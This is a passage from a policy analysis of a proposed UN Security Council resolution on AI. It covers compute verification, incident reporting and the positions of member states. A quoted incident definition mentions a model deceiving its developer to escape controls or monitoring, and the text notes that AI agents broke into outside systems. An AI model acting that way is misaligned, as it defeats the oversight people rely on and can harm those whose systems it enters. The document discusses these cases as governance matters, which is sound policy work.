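A manufacturer could bring a drone to a test range for an inspector to check its autonomous functions. The inspector would set out targets, cut the radio link and see whether the drone returned, circled or attacked. An attack would be strong evidence that the drone could act alone. If the drone returned, the inspector would learn only about the software on board that day, which the owner could replace overnight. A drone that accepted only software with the manufacturer's digital signature would be harder to alter. But the manufacturer could sign a more autonomous version, and a skilled owner could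 replace the drone's computer. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" degree today, and to a "limited" degree after five years of serious effort.

Armed groups will not submit their drones for testing or write model cards, so investigators would learn more from captured drones, which might still contain the targeting software and some trace of its supplier. This evidence would come too late to prevent the first attack, but it could help a government prosecute the supplier and stop further deliveries.

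### What inspectors could establish in a data centre

Most research on verifying AI agreements deals with rival states that agree to limit or test their largest models. Its findings therefore apply better to the part of the proposed resolution that covers large cloud customers than to the rest.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion even though they assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites, that algorithms will improve quickly and that armies will use AI for secret work. In one of their schemes, technicians would install special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres, and the states would build a separate data centre that all of them had inspected and trusted. This trusted centre could check confidential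 computations without revealing their contents to the other side.

MIRI is more optimistic about the present and says inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. The two assessments are compatible, because an inspector can see 10,000 chips in a building without knowing what they are calculating. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the paper behind MIRI's summary, that physical access can often make up for missing technology, which is true if the government concerned lets the inspectors in.

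In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate two tasks for inspectors: confirming that the declared work is what the operator says it is, and making sure that there is no undeclared work. After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they propose six methods.

| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but the security problems are severe |
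| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors rerun samples of the work and compare total computing with the sensor readings | Needs development and probably separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Ready, but effectiveness is uncertain |
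| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Simple, but accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Already in use elsewhere, but hard for third parties to check |

Rerunning samples can be very effective against a large violation. Suppose that prohibited training makes up a fraction $f$ of the work in a data centre's logs, and that inspectors rerun $n$ pieces chosen at random. Their chance of picking at least one prohibited piece is

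$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1 per cent of a data centre's work is prohibited, inspectors who check 300 random samples of that work have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. That is few samples for a data centre with 10,000 chips, which can do about 7.3 million chip-hours of work in a month.

The small fine-tuning job from the discussion of cloud computing takes only 33 of those chip-hours. To have the same chance of finding it, inspectors would have to rerun about 660,000 samples of one chip-hour each, or 9 per cent of all the computing the data centre had done. They would then have to recognise that the job was making a weapon.

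Power meters would not solve this problem. Even if inspectors could estimate a data centre's total computing to within 1 per cent, 73,000 chip-hours a month could still be missing from the records, enough for about 2,200 such jobs. This does not contradict Baker and colleagues, who limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Whistleblowers are also more likely in a company with hundreds of engineers than in a group of four friends.

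A further difficulty is who would do the inspecting. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution in 47.4 per cent of cases. Treaties between two countries did so in 4.9 per cent of cases; the parties nearly always inspected each other instead. The paper recommends a new AI inspectorate modelled partly on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has about 100 inspectors. The inspectorate would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

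They also found that states rarely demand a special inspection of a suspected violator backed by a great power. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This is a sensible idea for a treaty whose members have agreed to it in advance. The Council would find it much harder to adopt, because its permanent members would lose control they are used to having.

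### Telling other governments when something goes wrong

Several speakers at the Council's high-level meeting on AI on 23 September 2026 wanted governments and companies to share more information. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed systems that states could use to evaluate the most advanced models and verify each other's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also asked for common testing standards and a notification system for AI incidents significant to global security. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel, called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism.

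Incident reporting is much closer to what the Council does under Resolution 1540 than verification is, because it needs no inspectors or special chips. But Bengio is right that governments need a definition first. In June 2026 Anthropic offered one in a proposal for American legislation. A "critical safety incident" would be any of the following:

- someone steals a covered model's weights, or maliciously alters them;
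- a catastrophic risk from the model materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model and it kills or injures someone;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test of that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The item on stolen weights would suit a non-proliferation resolution well, because theft is a definite event and an early warning would give other governments time to look for the file. The rest of the definition is less suitable. If police arrested someone who was using a model to plan a chemical attack, the case might not count as an incident because no harm had occurred, but non-proliferation officials need to hear about such cases. An AI agent that broke into another company's network without hurting anyone might not count either. A Council definition should therefore include attempts by non-state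 actors, as paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already does.

Governments would also have to decide how much detail to share. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for rapid reporting and secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure. After a cyberattack in July that involved an autonomous agent, Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, which was the target, suggested making it mandatory to share full agent traces, the detailed records of what an agent did. These records would help defenders understand an attack but could also help someone repeat it. Governments could meet most of both demands by confidentially warning the countries at risk, then publishing a fuller account once the flaw had been fixed.

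### Private companies and secrets

Nicolini wants oversight of private developers. A Council resolution would normally make this the duty of the state, which would need a law compelling companies to cooperate and a regulator able to understand their answers. Hiring staff for the regulator would be difficult even for rich governments. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at \$80,000 to \$130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn \$500,000 to \$3 million.

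Without such a law, oversight depends on the company's consent. In June 2026, Amodei argued that outside testing of AI models should be mandatory and that governments should be able to block dangerous ones, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Three months later, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports. People in Britain feared that the US government alone would review the most advanced models. It had not published its framework, so other countries could not tell what its reviews involved. A Council resolution that left oversight to each developer's home government would also leave other states uninformed unless it required some disclosure to them.

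Disclosure can be dangerous, however, because the evidence that proves a developer's compliance may include its model weights, its customers' data or a description of its security. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some agreements. Trade secrets are easier to handle, because a national regulator can examine them in confidence and tell a UN committee only whether the company passed.

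Military secrets are harder to protect in this way, because the government itself has something to hide. It would almost certainly exempt its armed forces, and a developer could then avoid scrutiny by doing sensitive work under a defence contract. A resolution limited to non-state actors could allow much of this, because its purpose would be to keep listed weights and autonomous weapons away from armed groups. Other states would not need to know how an army used its own models. Verifying Nicolini's norms for human oversight would be far more intrusive, because it would require examining how the weapons work and how soldiers use them.

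Under a narrow resolution, governments could report each year how many transfer licences they had granted and refused, how many cloud providers they had audited, and whom they had prosecuted. They would report the theft of listed weights immediately. The annual figures would reveal more about enforcement than the text of a statute. A government could invent them, but companies and courts could often contradict it.

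Some of the technical work can begin before the Council agrees on anything. In August 2026 the think tank IFP recommended that countries with national AI institutes work together to build their capacity for verification. Those institutes could try audits and chip-location checks on willing companies and find out how easily a dishonest company could fool them.

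## Winning adoption in the Security Council

A resolution on AI would need nine votes and no veto, and in December 2026 it had no sponsor. The United States opposes anything it regards as global governance of AI, Russia says the Council is the wrong place for the subject, and China would probably resist limits on who may rent computers or download models. Resolution 1540 had a much better start. Some parts of the proposed resolution could still pass separately, but most of these would add little to what states must already do.

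### How Resolution 1540 won fifteen votes

President Bush asked for the resolution in September 2003, and American diplomats then spent about six months negotiating with the other four permanent members. The ten elected members did not receive a draft until late March 2004. By then every government with a veto found the text acceptable, so objections raised in April could change its wording but not prevent its adoption.

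The Americans made concessions to achieve this. In 2003 they had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which participating governments stop and search ships they suspect of carrying weapons materials. China would not accept a resolution that authorised such searches, and in the final text the Council merely "calls upon" states to cooperate against trafficking in ways consistent with international law. Countries without nuclear weapons wanted a commitment to disarmament, but got only a mention in the preamble, which creates no duty. Ahlström criticises the words "appropriate" and "effective" as vague, but they let the sponsors promise Pakistan that each country would decide the content of its own laws.

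The new duties were meant to keep weapons from private buyers and sellers, so the permanent members did not have to give up any of their own. An AI resolution would restrict them more. Nicolini's clauses on software, cloud computing and private development would first affect American and Chinese companies, and her clause on human oversight would affect the permanent members' own armed forces.

The United States also needed other countries' help in 2004. The Khan network had ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia and shipped goods through Dubai, and American law had little reach in either place. With AI, the United States can do much more alone. Its chip rules apply to data centres abroad, and in June 2026 a single letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. The United States therefore has less reason to make concessions for a Council resolution.

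### The United States, China and Russia

American opposition is fairly recent. In December 2024 the United States hosted the Council's second formal debate on AI. Nine months later its representative said it would "totally reject" international bodies' attempts to assert centralised control, and called concern about "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. On 23 September 2026 he told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security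 Council* (2026).

These statements do not quite rule out a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540, which would leave licensing and prosecution to national governments. Washington's order to Anthropic also showed that it does not object to controlling AI as such. But a binding resolution would limit Washington's freedom to change its policy. If the Council had required the January 2025 rule on model weights, the Commerce Department's decision not to enforce it could have put the United States in breach of international law.

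China's position is more mixed. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in September 2026 that states should firmly combat the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and cross-border criminal groups, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). This aim is close to the purpose of Resolution 1540. But in the same speech he defended every country's right to choose its own AI products and services, criticised exclusive "small circles" of countries, and encouraged open-source development. These positions would be hard to reconcile with licences for model weights or checks on cloud customers, especially as the American cloud rules are aimed mainly at Chinese companies.

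Fu also wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. This seems to favour the Council, but he linked it to a stronger voice for developing countries, and 178 of the UN's 193 members have no vote on the Council. China has also promoted its own institutions, including a new intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reports that Fu spoke at a March briefing on the 1540 Committee about recognising all nations' legitimate security concerns and removing the root causes of proliferation. A text containing only controls would probably not satisfy him.

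As the Stimson Center noted after the 2025 debate, Russia has long argued that work on AI in the Council would duplicate work elsewhere, such as the Geneva weapons talks and the General Assembly's cyber mechanism. In September 2026, Russia's UN mission also objected that Western countries predominate in the Council and might use it to impose a self-interested approach on everyone at the expense of more inclusive forums (RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026)).

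The Council's membership does not support this fear. Only six of the fifteen members in 2026 belong to NATO, based on the roll call from a vote on Red Sea shipping (UN Security Council, 2026). Those six could not reach the required nine votes alone, and Russia could veto the result anyway. The mission's real concern may be that the Council will get used to dealing with AI at all.

Russia has a further condition, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should decide nationally how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus. Resolution 1540 also works through national laws, but a government is not free to reject a law that the Council requires under Chapter VII.

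### France, Britain and the fear of exclusion

France comes closest to being a sponsor. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the September 2026 meeting and urged states to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI. France also gave the Council a reason to deal with AI, saying that it makes dual-use expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. This is a better argument than Nicolini's Libyan example, because the Council's 2004 finding of a threat to peace already covers two of the three fields. Still, France had cautioned a year earlier that the Council should work with other processes, including the AI summit series in which France takes part.

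Britain's foreign secretary asked for safe systems, transparent companies and better preparation for AI accidents. These requests are compatible with a Council resolution but do not require one.

Many developing countries want international rules on AI, though not necessarily the rules Nicolini proposes. In the 2025 debate, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's population but 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and companies holding so much power. These governments are asking for a larger share of the technology and of the rule-making, but licences and customer checks would mostly restrict their access to the technology.

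A sponsor could offer computing time for public research as well as training for export officials. Resolution 1540 provides for assistance, but mostly to help governments carry out its controls, and advice on supervising data centres is of little use to a country that has few of them.

### A year of meetings and one resolution

The Council's recent work on AI began with a cautious joint statement that Slovenia issued with France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025, the last day of Slovenia's term on the Council. The four recalled the Council's responsibility for peace and promised to "remain seized" of the implications of AI, which in UN language means keeping the matter under review. The Stimson Center points out that they took no position on AI governance, and links this careful wording to disagreement over whether the Council should have any role in it. The statement is not a Council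 decision, so it does not bind any state, including the four that issued it.

The Security Council's 23 September meeting was its first specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. AI agents had already broken into outside systems by then. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 General Assembly statements that week, compared with five delegations four years earlier. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Yoshua Bengio told the Council that it faced an "unprecedented threat" that no member could contain alone. Reuters also describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails.

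No draft resolution on AI followed. At the open debate on 24 November, Guterres said the Council had a special duty to keep competition over technology from destabilising peace. But for common baselines for frontier AI and methods of checking risks, he pointed to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the UN's scientific panel, Xinhua reports. The General Assembly set up both. Over eleven months, Council members had gone from noting the subject to hearing detailed warnings, but were no closer to a legal duty. Members of the group behind the December statement are also leaving the Council. Slovenia has already left, and the terms of Denmark and Greece expire at the end of 2026.

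Resolution 2840 on medical care, adopted two weeks after the debate, at least mentions AI. Massoud (2026), in *UN adopts resolution to protect hospitals in war zones*, calls it the first Council resolution on the humanitarian effect of emerging warfare technology. Its sentences on AI are weak, but in a stronger passage on computer attacks, the Council "demands" that warring parties refrain from unlawful digital interference that disrupts medical care, for example by deleting patient data. Fighters who wiped a hospital's records would violate this demand whether they used an AI agent or did it by hand.

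Even this passage does not require any government to control who gets hacking software, and it does not cover criminals who extort money from a hospital in peacetime. Human Rights Watch's *UN Security Council Addresses Attacks on Health* (2026) says the resolution reaffirms obligations states already have. The Council also said it intended to consider measures against attacks on medical care, possibly through existing sanctions, but it adopted none.

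The vote is still mildly encouraging. China voted for a text affirming the need for human judgment over lethal autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia, which had blocked a treaty mandate in Geneva a few weeks earlier, were the only members to abstain, and neither blocked the text. But they gave up almost nothing by abstaining, and an abstention on a long text about medical care is poor evidence of a government's view on two sentences about AI. The vote also did not cover software licences or cloud computing.

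### The divided vote in the General Assembly

The Assembly committee's vote in late November is even less of a guide to the proposed resolution. Russia introduced the draft, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of AI for development and calls for human rights to be protected throughout the life of an AI system, but it leaves out military uses of AI. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

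The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN figures in EconoTimes; Kommersant gives 42 abstentions. On the UN figures, only 43 per cent of the countries taking part voted in favour. It would be easy to conclude that most governments do not want UN rules on AI, but the reasons they gave were mostly different:

- The European Union, represented by Ireland, objected that the text broke with an earlier commitment and tried to steer another UN process before talks there had begun.
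- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Zambia abstained because there was no secured funding for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next global dialogue.

Mexico voted in favour but wanted the existing mandates respected. The European Union has one of the world's most extensive AI laws, so it can hardly object to regulation in principle. The argument was largely about who should write the text and where. That is still a bad sign for the Council, because governments that cannot agree on a forum for voluntary talks would probably fight harder over binding rules.

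The sponsor's identity also mattered. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov said the draft had the support of countries that wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations. A Council resolution restricting access to AI would invite the same complaint if France or the United States sponsored it.

### Counting to nine

The proposed resolution could pass even if the United States, China and Russia all abstained, as long as nine of the other twelve Council members voted for it. Among the 2026 members, sponsors might start with Britain, France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia, and would then need four of Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Panama asked for an international regulatory framework in the 2025 debate. Pakistan would be harder to persuade, given its view in 2004 that the Council cannot legislate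 for the world. Half the elected seats change hands in January 2027, so this count will soon be out of date.

The proposed resolution may get nine votes, but it is much less likely to get three abstentions from permanent members. Permanent members do sometimes let through resolutions they dislike, as China and Russia did earlier in 2026 when they abstained on Resolution 2812, about attacks on ships in the Red Sea, which passed with 13 votes. But the proposed resolution would oblige them to regulate their own technology companies, which Resolution 2812 did not, and a government that cannot accept that duty has strong reason to use its veto.

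### Other ways to make rules

A sponsor who cannot win in the Council has several alternatives, though each gives up some binding force, membership or speed.

| Route | Legal force | Who takes part | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Council resolution | Binding where the Council "decides" | 15 members vote, 193 states are bound | Months, once the permanent members agree |
| Better use of existing Council tools | Binding only through sanctions | 15 members, mainly on conflicts they already discuss | Some steps could start at once |
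| Counter-terrorism principles | None | 15 members agree on advice for all states | About a year |
| General Assembly process | None | All 193 states | Regular meetings, slow agreement |
| Treaty | Binding on states that join | Any state that chooses to | Usually years |
| US–China dialogue | None so far | Two states | Weeks or months |

In *Aware but Unwired*, the Center on International Cooperation favours using existing Council tools. It recommends regular briefings on AI, more attention to AI in reports on particular countries, stronger use of expert panels, and a clearer account of how AI relates to threats to the peace under Article 39. The Libyan case is a good argument for this approach. The Panel of Experts on Libya, one of these existing tools, wrote a short passage on the Kargu-2 that left the main facts open. A panel with a software specialist and access to the wreckage might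 have settled them. Several such investigations would give the Council much better grounds for finding a threat to the peace.

Existing sanctions can also impose binding obligations. If a supplier sends autonomous drones to a group under an arms embargo, the Council or one of its committees may be able to freeze the supplier's assets in every country. But sanctions respond to particular conflicts, so they would not oblige a peaceful country to secure a biological model in one of its universities.

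Counter-terrorism principles would reach more countries. The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee, which includes all fifteen Council members, agreed in Delhi in October 2022 to develop non-binding guidance on new technologies, and adopted principles on terrorist use of drones at the end of 2023. It could adopt similar principles for AI models. No permanent member defends terrorist use of AI, and voluntary guidance is easy to accept. But the Council's talks in September 2026 over what a statement on terrorism would say about technology were tense, which suggests that agreement would not come quickly.

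The General Assembly has the widest membership. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes an annual meeting on safe development, gaps in poorer countries' capacity and the compatibility of national rules. The Assembly discusses military AI separately. At informal talks in June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Countries that fear exclusion can take part in these talks and no country has a veto, but the Assembly can only make recommendations.

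A treaty could bind the states that join it, and the General Assembly can start negotiations even when powerful states object. It did so with the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in July 2017 after a few months of talks. No nuclear-armed state has joined. An AI treaty negotiated over American and Chinese objections could similarly lack the two countries whose companies make nearly all the leading models.

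The United States and China have started talking about AI. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports the announcement of a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In November Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

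A private understanding like this is easy to abandon, and it leaves out every country that complained of exclusion. But it could protect the most capable models much faster than 190 new national laws, and it could lead to a Council resolution. The United States settled the text of Resolution 1540 with the other permanent members before it approached anyone else, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would be the most plausible start for a text on AI.

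### Which clauses could pass separately

A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons has the best chance of adoption. According to Xinhua, Amodei cited it to the Council in September as an example of a narrow agreement that all countries could support. The United States has also shown some interest in the subject. In his General Assembly speech of September 2025, President Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

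A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be easy to accept because it would change little. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its member states to develop these weapons, and Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to prohibit non-state actors from doing so, with or without AI. A useful version would go further and require states to secure unpublished models that had given substantial help with such weapons in tests. Negotiators would then have to agree on who runs the tests and how much help is too much. China supports open-source AI, so it might also be wary of a list that could later grow.

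The Council can split even over biology. In November 2022 Russia asked it to investigate allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the ten elected members abstained. A sponsor who wanted the support of all five permanent members would leave out any power to investigate states.

A short clause against arming terrorists could also pass. It could forbid anyone to supply groups on the Council's sanctions lists with weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Using those lists would avoid a new argument over who is a terrorist. The Houthis, for example, are already under a Council arms embargo, and Yemen's representative warned in the 2025 debate about the technology they use against ships. The clause would mostly confirm existing duties, but it would make clear to national prosecutors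 that these weapons are covered.

The Council might also call upon states to warn each other when someone steals the weights of a dangerous model. As a recommendation, this would add little to what the United States and China have begun to do through their own incident channel. It would be much harder to persuade the United States to accept a binding version, because the government would then have to tell rivals about security failures at American companies.

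The Council could repeat the sentence on human oversight from Resolution 2840 in later texts, but the United States and Russia would oppose making such oversight a duty for armed forces, as they have in Geneva.

The broad clauses on software and cloud computing are the least likely to be adopted. Washington prefers its own controls, China would see the UN approve foreign restrictions on its companies, and many developing countries want more access to computing. A requirement that cloud providers check customers' names against the Council's sanctions lists might survive. The Council's asset freezes already forbid making "economic resources" available to people and groups on several of those lists, and rented computing time arguably counts as such a resource.
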